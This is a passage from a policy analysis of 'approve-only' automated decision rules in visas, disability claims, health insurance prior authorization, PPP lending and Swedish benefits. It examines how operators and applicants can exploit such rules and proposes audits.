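Delaying a decision can still be unlawful. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes British law using a hypothetical lender whose software withholds uncertain predictions from loan officers. Applicants from groups that lenders have served badly tend to have thin credit histories, so more of them would go to manual review, wait longer and depend on one officer's judgment. The Equality Act 2010 restricts neutral rules that put people with a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, at a particular disadvantage. The paper argues that a confidence threshold could be such a rule. The lender would have to show that the threshold was a proportionate way to reduce mistakes, and a court could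 ask why the lender hadn't first corrected the model's estimates for the affected groups.

Sargeant and colleagues prefer to show the officer the uncertain prediction with a warning. That works poorly under an approve-only rule, because "probably invalid, but uncertain" is still a recommendation to refuse. If the software displayed only its favorable predictions, officers would soon learn that a blank space meant the prediction was not favorable.

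Unequal referral can leave one group worse off than under full human review, even when the system helps people overall. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 requests come equally from two groups, each with 400 valid requests. The software approves the same 590 valid requests as before, but 354 are from the first group and only 236 are from the second, whose records are harder to read.

| | First group | Second group | Both |
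|---|---|---|---|
| Valid requests | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| Valid requests referred | 46 | 164 | 210 |
| Wrongful denials if a human decides everything (10% error) | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Wrongful denials of referred cases at 10% error | 5 | 16 | 21 |
| Wrongful denials of referred cases at 25% error | 12 | 41 | 53 |

If the reviewer's error rate stays at 10 percent, both groups benefit, though the second still has more than three times as many wrongful denials as the first. If the rate rises to 25 percent on referred cases, the second group ends up slightly worse off than under full human review, but an operator that published only the overall total would still appear to have succeeded.

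### Canada's visitor visas

Canada's visitor visa system is one of the longest-running examples of this design. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) introduced the design in 2018 to handle the large number of online applications from China and India. In January 2022 it updated the models for those two countries and added a third for applicants from every other country, according to IRCC's *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a briefing note for the minister.

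Canada's tool approves only the eligibility part of a routine application, such as one from someone the country has approved for a visit within the past ten years. Eligibility includes whether the applicant can pay for the trip and will leave on time. An officer then does the remaining checks and makes the final decision. Complex applications go directly to an officer, who reviews everything.

Officers wrote some of the tool's rules, and machine learning produced others from past applications. The learned part is a *decision tree*, a series of questions that sorts applications into smaller and smaller groups. Das and colleagues report that Canada's National Research Council reviewed the model and praised its transparency. The council suggested trying more complex techniques, but the department kept the decision trees because people can follow how they reach a result.

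According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the department estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar file. This differs from *p*, the probability that an application meets the criteria. If officers wrongly refused a certain kind of applicant in the past, a model trained on their decisions would learn not to approve such applicants. It would not refuse them either, but would keep referring them to officers, the group that made the original mistakes.

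In 2022 a parliamentary committee investigated why approval rates for study permits among French-speaking African applicants had fallen as low as 27 percent, and concluded that racial bias was a factor, according to New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*. Study permits don't go through the visitor visa model, and the Government of Canada says their sorting tool uses only rules that officers wrote. But the finding shows that past decisions are an unreliable guide to who deserves a permit.

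Officers don't see the tool's analysis or its sorting rules, but they can presumably tell when a file needs a full review rather than only the final checks, and infer that the tool didn't approve it. The department seems aware of this, since it teaches officers that a file without automatic approval should not necessarily be refused. The clinicians had to confirm a similar statement, and they still undertreated their patients.

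Most of the referred cases probably still end in approval. IRCC says so about visitor records, which let people already in Canada extend their stay and are processed with a similar tool. It doesn't give a percentage, and it doesn't make the same claim about visitor visas.

The system saves work on simple files. In 2022 the department told a parliamentary committee that it could assess eligibility on these files 87 percent faster, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022). At that rate, a ten-minute check would take about 80 seconds. The figure covers only the eligibility check on simple files, not the applicant's total wait. Complex files could also move faster if officers spent the saved time on them, but in its 2026 note the department says only that technology "might help some clients" get decisions sooner. Das and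 colleagues argue that the gains go mainly to people with straightforward cases, while those facing the most uncertainty get little relief.

The Toronto researchers could not test this because they had no data on approval rates or waiting times for routine and complex files. In the Reddit posts they studied, applicants guess at how much money they need in the bank, or whether an American visa speeds up their application.

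Immigration lawyer Zeynab Ziaie Moayyed told New Canadian Media that internal figures suggest officers spend less than two minutes on each temporary resident application. She also argued that officers look for reasons to refuse once a file is flagged as high-risk. The article doesn't include the figures. An average below two minutes might combine very quick checks of files the tool has approved with longer reviews of the others, so it doesn't show how carefully officers read complex applications.

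Her point about flags may also concern a different program. Since 2023 the department has used an Integrity Trends Analysis Tool to look for patterns in confirmed fraud and pick out applications that need more verification. IRCC says it does not share this tool's results directly with the officers deciding those applications. Ziaie Moayyed has seen risk-indicator language in officers' notes only a handful of times in thousands of cases. That is consistent with the department's account, but also with officers not recording what influenced them.

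Another lawyer, Yameena Ansari, said that applicants have no formal way to challenge how the tool classified them, and that the records they can obtain don't clearly show whether the tool played any role. A refused applicant can ask the department to reconsider or go to the Federal Court, but both review the officer's refusal, not the tool's earlier classification.

The department already collects data that could settle part of the argument. To check its tool, it has officers fully review some of the applications that the tool would approve. If, for example, officers refused 6 percent of these, a second officer who didn't know the first result could review the refused applications and help determine whether the tool or the first officer was wrong. The department could also compare the results by nationality. According to New Canadian Media, no independent review has examined whether the system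 produces uneven outcomes.

### Disability claims in the United States

The US Social Security Administration uses a predictive model to pick out disability claims for what it calls Quick Disability Determinations. Federal regulations reserve this track for claims that are very likely to succeed and that examiners can verify quickly. The model only moves a claim forward in the queue. An examiner still decides whether to approve it, and a claim that turns out to be less clear returns to the ordinary process.

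The more claims the model removes, the more the mix of remaining claims changes. Suppose 350 of every 1,000 claims are valid, and the model selects 60, of which 57 are valid. The invalid share rises only from 65 percent of all claims to 69 percent of those remaining, so an examiner who receives an ordinary claim learns almost nothing from knowing that the model did not select it. In the insurance example, where software approves 600 of 1,000 requests, the invalid share more than doubles. Automating more approvals therefore saves an operator more work but also makes each referral look more suspicious.

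Both governments could measure this effect by comparing applicants just above and just below the fast-track cutoff, who have nearly the same chance of qualifying. If approval rates fall sharply at the cutoff, the sorting itself has probably changed the result.

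## How operators get round the rule

An operator can leave every refusal to a human and still refuse more people than a legislature expected. The operator controls which requests its software approves, what reviewers see, how it judges their work and how long referred cases wait. It can also call a refusal something else, or approve a request and later demand the money back.

The best evidence comes from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS, which owns the insurer Aetna. Together the three companies covered nearly 60 percent of people in Medicare Advantage. All three told the subcommittee that their automation could only approve requests and that human reviewers handled the rest. The staff wrote that this "may be true as a technical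 matter" but suspected that some insurers were pressing reviewers to follow the software.

### Rising denials at UnitedHealthcare

The investigation focused on post-acute care, the nursing or rehabilitation that patients receive after leaving an ordinary hospital. UnitedHealthcare initially refused 10.9 percent of requests for it in 2020, 16.3 percent in 2021 and 22.7 percent in 2022, and introduced several automation projects over the same period. The table gives the rates for each type of facility, with denials calculated from the report's figures.

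| Facility | Denial rate, 2020 | Denial rate, 2022 | Additional denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled nursing facility | 4.1% | 12.6% | about 26,200 |
| Inpatient rehabilitation facility | 41.8% | 71.4% | about 18,700 |
| Long-term acute care hospital | 50.9% | 83.7% | about 3,400 |
| All three | 10.9% | 22.7% | about 48,300 |

The timing doesn't prove that automation caused the increase. Requests also grew, and the pandemic disrupted hospitals and admission rules throughout the period. In 2021 UnitedHealthcare also moved management of this care to naviHealth, which its parent, UnitedHealth Group, had bought the year before. NaviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care. But UnitedHealth has told a court that naviHealth does not use nH Predict for inpatient rehabilitation or long-term acute care hospitals, which account for about 46 percent of the additional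 denials. If that was also true in 2022, something else must explain much of the rise.

MACPAC, citing a 2026 paper by Mello and colleagues, noted that no study has compared denial rates with and without automation. The Senate figures can't show how automation affects denial rates because they have no comparison group. They also don't show which denials were wrong.

UnitedHealthcare's figures show why regulators need denial rates for each type of care. Its overall denial rate barely moved, from 7.3 percent in 2019 to 7.6 percent in 2022, so the figure insurers had to report would have hidden the change in particular types of care. The agency that runs Medicare had declined to require a breakdown by service because it thought so much information could overwhelm the public. In August 2024 it proposed collecting the data for its own oversight.

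Some states also rely on reporting. Washington has annual reports on AI-aided denials, and Maryland's HB 1563 concerns the reporting of denial rates. In the Senate investigation, detailed figures served as a warning because they showed an increase that the public totals had hidden. It is unclear whether publishing such figures would lead insurers to deny fewer requests. A regulator would still have to check whether a rising rate meant more wrongful denials or better detection of invalid requests.

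### Sending more cases to reviewers

The simplest way to weaken an approve-only rule is to make automatic approval harder to get. If an insurer raises the threshold for automatic approval from a 95 to a 99 percent probability that the request is valid, its software still refuses nobody, but more patients have to wait for a reviewer, who may refuse them.

In 2021, UnitedHealthcare considered a model that sorted requests into those it could "auto approve" and those it would "force pend", meaning set aside for staff. The model took into account how often the company currently refused the service, the service's potential for fraud or waste, and how much money an automatic approval would save in reviewers' time. According to the minutes of an internal committee, the model shortened the handling of cases in tests, increased the denial rate, and found evidence against approval that the original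 reviewers had missed.

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations noted that clinicians still made these denials. If the company's explanation was right, some of the extra refusals were correct, but the minutes don't establish that because UnitedHealthcare was checking its own model. The minutes show that the committee tentatively approved the model and planned to consider later whether some rules should change from automatic decision to "force pend". They are evidence that an insurer considered moving the threshold, but not that it did so to refuse valid requests.

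CVS's documents show how much an insurer can save by denying claims. In October 2022 the company estimated that automatically approving up to 174,000 initial reviews of hospital and other inpatient admissions would save at most $13.3 million in administrative costs. It estimated that 225,000 denials of such claims had saved $2.5 billion in medical costs. That is about $76 per automatic approval and $11,100 per denial.

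Under the formula for choosing when to refer a case, an insurer that counted only these two amounts would automatically approve only requests that were at least 99.3 percent likely to be valid. If waiting for a reviewer cost the patient another $500, including that cost would lower the threshold to about 94.8 percent. An insurer that ignores patients' waiting time will therefore refer too many cases, even if it estimates every probability correctly.

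CVS tested a model for inpatient requests at two settings on nearly half a million Medicare Advantage requests. One setting was meant to "maximize savings" and the other to "maximize auto-approvals". The company counted an approval as a mistake if its own staff thought the request should have been denied.

| | Maximize savings | Maximize auto-approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals counted as mistakes | 1.5% | 2.1% |
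| Estimated net result | $3.6 million saved | More than $400,000 lost |

At the savings setting, mistakes were about ten times as common for post-acute care as for ordinary hospital admissions. A later presentation suggested automatically approving 12.2 percent of the Medicare Advantage division's inpatient requests overall, but only 2 percent of those for post-acute care. CVS told the subcommittee that it did not use these models to decide admissions in the years under investigation, and that it kept trying to approve more cases automatically. In 2023 it began using a model for skilled nursing facilities only.

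Current approve-only laws generally let the operator set the threshold for automatic approval. SB 1120 requires insurers to review their tools' performance periodically but doesn't set a minimum share of requests that software must approve. California, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas do require insurers to let regulators audit their automation tools on request, according to MACPAC.

An audit should cover changes to the threshold as well as the code. The insurer could record each change, the reason for it, and the resulting rates of referral and refusal. Independent clinicians could then review a random sample of the refused cases that the old setting would have approved. If most of those patients met the criteria, the regulator could require the insurer to restore the old threshold.

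Finding wrongful denials through audits evidently isn't enough to stop them. In 2022 the inspector general of the federal health department reported that, in a sample of prior authorization requests that Medicare Advantage plans had denied, 13 percent met Medicare's coverage rules. The Senate staff concluded that the government's annual audits had repeatedly found inappropriate denials without curbing them. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley later wrote to the same three insurers about two newer inspector general reports, whose findings they said closely matched those of the Senate report, according to the Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal's *Blumenthal and Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

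### Preparing the refusal for a signature

Software can also do nearly all the work of a denial. It might pick out the unfavorable facts in a patient's file, select the criterion the patient fails and draft the letter, so that a physician only has to sign. The physician has less need to open the file when the draft is more complete.

The Senate documents describe milder versions of this. In April 2021 UnitedHealthcare's committee approved a tool that pointed clinicians to important evidence in a file. According to the minutes, the tool was never a valid reason to approve or deny a request, and clinicians had to verify the evidence. In tests, it had cut the time for a review by six to ten minutes. Clinicians may have saved that time by searching less, or by not reading evidence that the tool had left out.

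Reviewers at CVS could see the recommendations of the company's predictive software. CVS said it did not direct reviewers to read those recommendations or base their evaluations on them. Hiding the recommendations would have been a stronger safeguard.

The clearest allegation that people sign off on an algorithm's denials without reviewing them is still the one about Cigna's PxDx process. Plaintiffs suing Cigna over the process have asked to represent 3 million members, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026).

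Texas's ban probably covers a refusal drafted by an algorithm, while "sole basis" laws give operators more room to use such drafts. SB 1120 falls between them, since a clinician may read a draft but must also consider the patient's own circumstances.

A minimum review standard could require the reviewer to open the file, record the evidence she relied on, and reach a preliminary decision before seeing any draft. Inspectors could check the order of these steps in the software's log. A minimum review time alone would be easy to get round, because a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

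The experiments that support preliminary decisions may not apply to insurers' physicians, and the federal government has not collected the information needed to find out. Commenters on a 2024 federal rule asked that insurers report which software and people were involved in each decision. The agency replied that the benefit did not justify the additional work.

### Targets and the nH Predict lawsuits

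A reviewer with full authority to override the software may still hesitate if her employer measures how often she does it. The best-documented dispute over targets for reviewers concerns nH Predict.

The algorithm compares a new patient with about six million others in a database to predict how many days of care the patient will need, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in a newsletter critical of insurers. In a 2019 document, naviHealth predicted that one patient would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility. The patient's attorney said naviHealth issued a denial on day 17.

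The news organization STAT reported that managers later set a goal for clinical employees to keep rehabilitation stays within 1 percent of the projected days, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, it left almost no room for clinical judgment. If it applied to an employee's average, one patient could stay longer than projected only if others left earlier.

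Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family then paid for his care for nearly a year, until he died. His estate leads the class action that includes Carol Clemens, the patient who suffered a brain bleed after going home.

The complaint says that patients who appealed nH Predict denials won about 90 percent of the time, but that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Because appealed denials are not a random sample, it is wrong to call the 90 percent figure an error rate, as many news stories do. On the complaint's figures, appeals overturned fewer than 2 in every 1,000 denials.

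UnitedHealthcare denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. It told The Minnesota Star Tribune that medical directors make these decisions under Medicare's criteria, and that staff use the naviHealth tool to suggest and plan care (*Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*, 2025). In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim held that federal law barred most of the plaintiffs' claims. He let two proceed, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the company had promised in its insurance documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions.

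The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) may produce the evidence needed to judge the target's effect. On March 9 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents, going back to November 2017, on the evaluation, pay and discipline of the coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about post-acute care. It must also disclose what it designed nH Predict to achieve, how much it expected to save on post-acute claims, and how its AI Review Board oversaw the tool. It may withhold the source code, data and rules. Putting staff records ahead of the code is sensible, because a staff target could turn even an accurate forecast into a wrongful denial.

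UnitedHealth called the idea that nH Predict had made any coverage decisions a "faulty premise", and the judge left that question for later.

The parties now also disagree about damages. According to the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion for Leave* (2026), one measure would be how much members overpaid for insurance because software replaced the claims review they had been promised. On this theory, members paid for human review, so even those whose claims were correctly denied may have overpaid. In August 2026 UnitedHealth asked to add a defense under the filed-rate doctrine, which limits lawsuits over prices that companies have filed with regulators. The plaintiffs say the request came more than a year too late.

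Magistrate Judge Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask for class status. The case should be ready for trial around December 6, 2027. Humana, which has used naviHealth since 2017, faces its own class action on nearly identical facts, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered.

Other insurers' documents show that pressure on reviewers can come from sources other than an algorithm. CVS planned to set up a medical review team and judge it partly by how much the team reduced stays in nursing and rehabilitation facilities. The plan depended on the success of an AI program for monitoring patients, which CVS ended in 2023.

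Humana refused 39.9 percent of requests for long-term acute care hospitals in 2020 and 61.4 percent in 2022. In late 2021 it held two training sessions on these requests, each for more than 120 reviewers. At each session in 2020, only seven had evaluated the sample cases. In one presentation, Humana stressed that this care was a "high cost intervention". The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found no evidence of whether predictive software contributed to the increase. Humana's sessions used accepted medical criteria, and it had already refused 57.3 percent of requests in 2019, before it relaxed some requirements during the pandemic.

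Approve-only laws rarely address such pressure. SB 1120 bars tools from replacing health care providers' decision-making, and a rigid target could arguably breach that, but the act sets no rules for reviewers' targets or pay. Medicaid's managed-care regulations are more direct and forbid plans to pay reviewers in ways that reward them for denying medically necessary care. An operator could still use discipline or promotion to get the same result, so a better rule would cover every form of evaluation. It could require operators to judge reviewers by whether independent clinicians agree with a random sample of both their approvals and their refusals.

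### Medicare's WISeR pilot

The federal government has created a similar incentive in WISeR, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction model. This pilot began in six states in January 2026 and covers selected services in traditional Medicare, the program the government runs directly. The services include skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and a type of knee surgery for arthritis. Technology companies review requests with the help of AI, but only a licensed clinician may deny one. The government pays the companies a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for quality.

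Under WISeR, a human clinician decides every refusal, but her employer is paid more when she refuses. Suppose a company receives 10 percent of averted spending and reviews a request for a $20,000 procedure. A refusal that stands would earn it $2,000, while the clinician's time might cost $30. An approval would earn it no share of averted spending. The company also has less reason than an insurer to limit refusals, because an insurer may lose a dissatisfied member or have to pay for later complications.

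A quality adjustment helps only if it is large enough. If audits catch one wrongful refusal in ten, such refusals stay profitable on average unless the company loses at least $20,000 for each one caught. A flat fee for each review would remove the incentive to refuse, though the company might then rush its reviews. The government could address that by auditing both approvals and refusals.

By early October 2026 the pilot had run for only nine months, too short to learn how patients fared after their requests were refused. A fall in spending would not show that the pilot worked, because wrongful denials also reduce spending. A fair test would compare the six states with similar ones, track patients' health and resubmitted requests, and include an independent review of refusals.

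### Calling a clinical refusal administrative

If a rule bans software from making clinical refusals, an operator can avoid it by labelling the refusals administrative. For example, its system might close a request for a knee scan as "incomplete" because the therapy notes are missing. Operators have a reason to do this when a ban covers only decisions about medical necessity, as SB 1120's does.

The evidence doesn't show that any of the three insurers relabeled clinical refusals in this way. The one state that told MACPAC about automated administrative denials described ordinary clerical problems. But some UnitedHealthcare documents show how an intake form can affect the outcome. In April 2022 naviHealth told staff who took requests by phone not to guide doctors' offices or give them answers to its questions. It said the goal was to admit appropriate patients promptly to the appropriate level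 of care. The instruction could prevent coaching, but it could also lead a caller with a valid request to omit a fact she would have supplied if she had known it mattered.

Regulators could require insurers to report separately how many requests they closed for missing information, how many of those doctors resubmitted, and how many of the patients eventually got the care. A high approval rate after resubmission would suggest the original form or checklist was at fault. New federal rules require many plans to give doctors a specific reason for a refusal, which should make misleading labels easier to spot. A clinician could also check a sample of the closed files to see whether the missing item was clerical or part of the medical criteria.

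### Letting people give up

Referring a case for review can have the same effect as denying it if reviewers can't keep up. If an insurer's algorithm refers 400 cases a week and its reviewers can decide 350, the backlog grows by 50 a week. While they wait, some patients will pay for care themselves, accept a cheaper alternative or stop asking. The insurer then saves money without recording a denial.

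The Senate documents show conditions that could cause such delays, but no plan to cause them. In January 2019, CVS expected requests for surgeries and other procedures to grow by 16 percent that year in the division that included Medicare Advantage, while it cut the clinical team from 242 people to 220. Without automation, each remaining employee would have had about 28 percent more requests. CVS was developing software to take over some of that work, so the figures don't prove that patients waited longer.

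In a training presentation, Humana told reviewers not to approve a long-term acute care hospital just because cheaper facilities might decline a patient with complex or costly needs. It said the patient could stay in the ordinary hospital while staff sorted the problem out. A refusal could leave the patient waiting there before anyone had found a facility to take them.

Waiting can also discourage appeals, and software could help an operator predict who will appeal anyway. In late 2022 and early 2023 a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to lead to an appeal. The group said its aim was to make the correct decision early. But if the company corrected only those cases, its record on appeal would improve while patients less likely to appeal remained wrongly refused.

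Suppose an insurer would wrongly refuse 1,000 patients and expects 100 of them to appeal. By approving those 100 in advance, it could avoid nearly all its lost appeals and leave the other 900 mistakes in place. Humana had a reason to care about lost appeals, because reversals by the outside appeals body affected its public quality rating. Regulators should therefore sample refusals that nobody appealed.

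Deadlines limit delay, and deemed approval makes it expensive for insurers to miss them. In Nebraska, the insurer with a growing backlog would have to cover the 50 requests it leaves undecided each week, which would give it a reason to hire another reviewer.

The insurer could still rush to refuse cases just before the deadline, but a regulator could detect this by comparing refusal rates on the final day with those earlier in the week. The regulator should also count requests that doctors withdraw, since an insurer might otherwise meet every deadline by persuading doctors to withdraw requests and resubmit them. There is little direct evidence on how well deemed approval prevents these tactics.

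### Approving now and reclaiming later

The last method uses automatic approval. Software approves a payment quickly, and the operator reviews it after the recipient has spent the money. If a program later classifies the payment as a mistake and issues a repayment demand, the operator has only postponed the refusal.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the clearest documented case of automated recovery, although people, not software, may have approved the original payments. Private insurers also reclaim large sums. UnitedHealth tried to recover nearly $5.1 million from a dental provider, which sued to stop it, and a federal judge let the suit go ahead, according to Adlin's *UnitedHealth Can't Toss Dental Co.'s $5M Reimbursement Suit* (2026). The dispute is not evidence that software approved the payments, or that an insurer approved claims intending to reclaim the money.

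Existing law partly prevents this. Once a Medicare Advantage plan has approved care in advance, federal rules generally forbid it to refuse payment later for lack of medical necessity, unless it has good cause to reopen the decision or reliable evidence of fraud. California also bars health plans from withdrawing an authorization after a doctor has provided the treatment in good faith. These rules protect advance approvals better than they protect welfare benefits or payments for care that needed no authorization.

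For those payments, a legislature could require human review of each recovery and set a deadline like Indiana's 180 days. It could also make the operator absorb the cost of its own mistakes when the recipient gave accurate information. The operator would then have a reason to check automatic approvals early, before a correction would cost the recipient much.

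## How applicants exploit automatic approval, and what wrongful approvals cost

Applicants can exploit an approve-only rule because no human reviews a false request that the software approves. Suppose a false claim is worth $1,000 and costs $10 to prepare, and the software approves one in 20. If reviewers refuse the other 19 with no further consequences, 20 attempts cost $200 and bring in $1,000.

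Letting software refuse the other 19 claims would make little difference to this calculation, but having a person review every claim would change it, because the successful claim would then have to get past the reviewer too. A dishonest applicant does take some risk when a claim is referred, since the reviewer may spot the lie, but this deters people only if the operator does more than refuse the claim. For example, it could recheck everything it had previously approved for the same applicant.

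### Learning what the software accepts

An approval that arrives within seconds almost certainly came from software, so a clinic can tell which of its requests passed without human review. A billing company that files 10,000 requests a year for many clinics can compare the ones that passed this way with the ones that didn't, which a patient with a single request cannot do. It might find that requests for "physical therapy" are approved automatically and requests for "supervised exercise" are not.

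Applicants can often find out what approval requires. Indiana requires insurers to publish their prior authorization requirements, and new federal rules make many plans give doctors a specific reason for each refusal. This information helps applicants correct honest mistakes, but it can also show them which fact to falsify.

Shaping a request to fit the criteria isn't necessarily dishonest. If the knee patient did six weeks of supervised exercise with a physical therapist, a clinic that calls it "physical therapy" is accurately using words the software can match. If she did three weeks and the clinic writes six, the request is false. A harder case is a doctor who orders therapy he expects to be useless, only so that the scan will qualify. Everything in the request is true, but the patient loses six weeks and the insurer pays for the therapy.

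One way to tell tailoring from deception is to ask whether a reviewer who knew everything the clinic knew would still find that the request met the criteria. She would in the case of the useless therapy, so the criteria are at fault.

### Language models on both sides

Software has made it much easier to tailor requests. According to MACPAC, doctors' offices can use automation to fill in forms, check a request against the insurer's policy and predict the decision while the patient is still there. The commission cites a 2023 case study in which generative AI cut the time to draft a request for orthopedic surgery from one or two hours to ten minutes. Insurers are automating too. KFF reports that 84 percent of the 93 companies in the insurance commissioners' survey used AI or machine learning for some purpose.

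Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) examine this contest in *The AI Arms Race In Health Insurance Utilization Review* and warn that AI could leave the process with "supercharged flaws". They evaluated 21 tools, according to the trade publication BenefitsPRO (2026), which describes insurers using automation to speed up denials while providers use AI to write appeals. *AI as Administrative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that both sides profit as the contest escalates, even though the health system's total costs rise. Pennic (2026), in *The AI Arms Race*, says a report by PHTI, an institute that evaluates health technology, gave a similar warning about "bot wars" and medical costs.

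Better letters can still help patients. Few people appeal a refusal, partly because appeals take time to write, and a tool can draft one in minutes. Clearer requests also let software approve more of the people who qualify. The example of 1,000 requests, 800 of them valid, shows the possible gains and losses if every clinic started using a letter-writing tool. The figures in the second column are invented.

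| | Before | With letter-writing tools |
|---|---|---|
| Valid requests approved by software | 590 | 750 |
| Invalid requests approved by software | 10 | 60 |
| Requests referred to a reviewer | 400 | 190 |
| Wrongful denials, if the reviewer refuses 10% of valid requests | 21 | 5 |

If each wrongful denial costs a patient $5,000, the tools save patients $80,000. If each wrongful approval costs the insurer $1,000 and each review costs it $50, the insurer loses $50,000 on the extra wrongful approvals and saves $10,500 in reviewers' time. The tools do more good than harm overall, but the insurer is $39,500 worse off and has a reason to make automatic approval harder to get. Clinics without the tools would then have to meet a stricter threshold with the same plain letters as before. These clinics may often be small, since some of the people MACPAC interviewed said that smaller and often rural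 health systems struggle to afford automation.

An insurer may not know how many invalid requests its software approves. Many insurers don't document how accurate their models are, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making*, which is based on the study by Mello and colleagues. No one MACPAC interviewed reported developing measures of how well automated tools perform.

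Language models can also produce false requests without anyone intending to cheat. A model trained on many successful letters might write that the patient completed six weeks of therapy because such letters usually include that statement, and a busy doctor might sign without noticing the error. The evidence on drafting time doesn't show how often this happens.

### The Paycheck Protection Program

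The Paycheck Protection Program (PPP) drew false applications to fast lenders on a large scale. The US government set it up in 2020 to help small businesses pay their staff during the pandemic. Private lenders made the loans and collected fees, but the government covered the loss if a borrower defaulted. It also forgave loans that met the program's conditions. Between April 2020 and May 2021, the program distributed more than $793 billion. Fintech lenders, which take applications online and rely heavily on software, made less than 5 percent of the loans in the first round and over 80 percent by the end.

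Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2023), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, compared the loan records with other data and looked for four main warning signs:

- the business did not appear in official registers;
- several loans went to the same residential address;
- the pay claimed per employee was far above the average for that industry and area; or
- the borrower had reported a very different number of jobs to another relief program.

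The McCombs School of Business' *Uncovering COVID-19 Loan Fraud Schemes* reports that about 12 percent of all loans showed at least one sign of possible fraud, compared with 23 percent of fintech loans. Griffin (2022) told a congressional subcommittee in *Testimony by Professor John M. Griffin* that the flagged loans numbered 1.41 million and were worth $64.2 billion, and that a broader count reached $117.3 billion. He also said fintech loans were 6.52 times as likely to be fraudulent. "Fraudulent" is stronger than the evidence allows because, as he acknowledged, each sign is a reason for suspicion, not proof. The measures include some honest borrowers and miss some dishonest ones.

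Some patterns suggest that applicants had learned which applications would be approved. The share of flagged loans rose as applications approached what borrowers believed was a $100,000 limit, especially at fintech lenders. In downtown Chicago, 938 loans, all for $20,000, went to businesses that claimed to grow miscellaneous crops. Many borrowers reported ten employees to the other relief program but only themselves to the PPP.

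At ten large fintech lenders, more than a quarter of the loans looked suspicious, but Square and Intuit, which also lent online, had some of the lowest rates of any lender. Both already had many customers and a reputation to protect. The Cato Institute's *Fintech Fraud or Federal Failure* blames the program's rules, which paid lenders whether or not they examined the risks. Weak incentives probably explain why so many lenders checked so little, but not why some did much better under the same rules.

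The PPP wasn't an approve-only system, because no rule required a human to make refusals. The study also compares types of lenders rather than software with people. Dishonest borrowers may have sought out lax lenders, although the difference between lender types remained after the study controlled for many loan and borrower characteristics. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that quick approvals attract false claims when the approver loses nothing by approving them.

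### Sweden's parental benefit

Sweden's parental benefit is much closer to an approve-only design. Försäkringskassan, the social insurance agency, automated these decisions in 2014. Its software checks conditions such as the parent's insurance status, income and right to benefit for that child. It can grant a request but cannot refuse one, even in part, so a caseworker decides the rest. *Automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2020), a report by Riksrevisionen, the national audit office, found that software alone made 56 percent of the 3.3 million decisions in 2019. Those decisions took 3.1 days on average, compared with 8.3 days for all decisions. The report also found that automation had reduced the agency's costs.

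The agency had known for years that some parents claimed the benefit for days on which they were working. In 2016 it examined 1,000 randomly chosen cases and found errors in 10 percent of them, affecting 2 percent of the days it had paid for. Some applicants had made honest mistakes and others had lied. The sample doesn't measure the software alone, because caseworkers still took part in many decisions then.

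Despite this result, the agency had no permanent random or risk-based checks on the benefit six years after automating it. It began checking another 10,000 randomly selected cases in September 2019 and planned to finish by April 2020, but had still not finished that October. A related benefit, for parents who stay home with a sick child, already had both kinds of check.

The Swedish National Audit Office (Riksrevisionen) found similar gaps elsewhere. Staff at the tax agency sometimes skipped checks that the system had assigned to them. The transport agency made no random or risk-based checks of learner's permits and had no plans to start, partly because it thought the law restricted such checks. The office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020, English summary) concluded that the agencies were poorly equipped to find and correct wrong decisions.

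The auditors also found that 12 of the 13 agencies they surveyed had discovered errors in their automated processes. The agencies were as likely to learn of a wrong decision from a member of the public or a caseworker as from their own follow-up, according to *Riksrevisionens rapport om automatiserat beslutsfattande i statsförvaltningen* (2021), a report by the parliamentary committee Konstitutionsutskottet.

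The government told parliament in 2021 that the agencies were already improving their checks, and it declined to order new guidance. Later events concern other benefits or other kinds of software. Försäkringskassan stopped using a machine learning model that selected people for fraud checks, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. Journalists had reported in 2024 that the model flagged some groups disproportionately. The data protection authority, IMY, began examining the agency's checks on the sick-child benefit in June 2025 and has closed the case, according to its *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*.

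In 2026 the audit office found that Försäkringskassan and the pensions agency still handled changes in people's circumstances poorly, this time in disability and housing benefits (Riksrevisionen, *Ändrade förhållanden*, 2026). None of this includes a newer error rate for parental benefit, and the 2016 figure is too old to treat as current.

### How a random audit measures hidden errors

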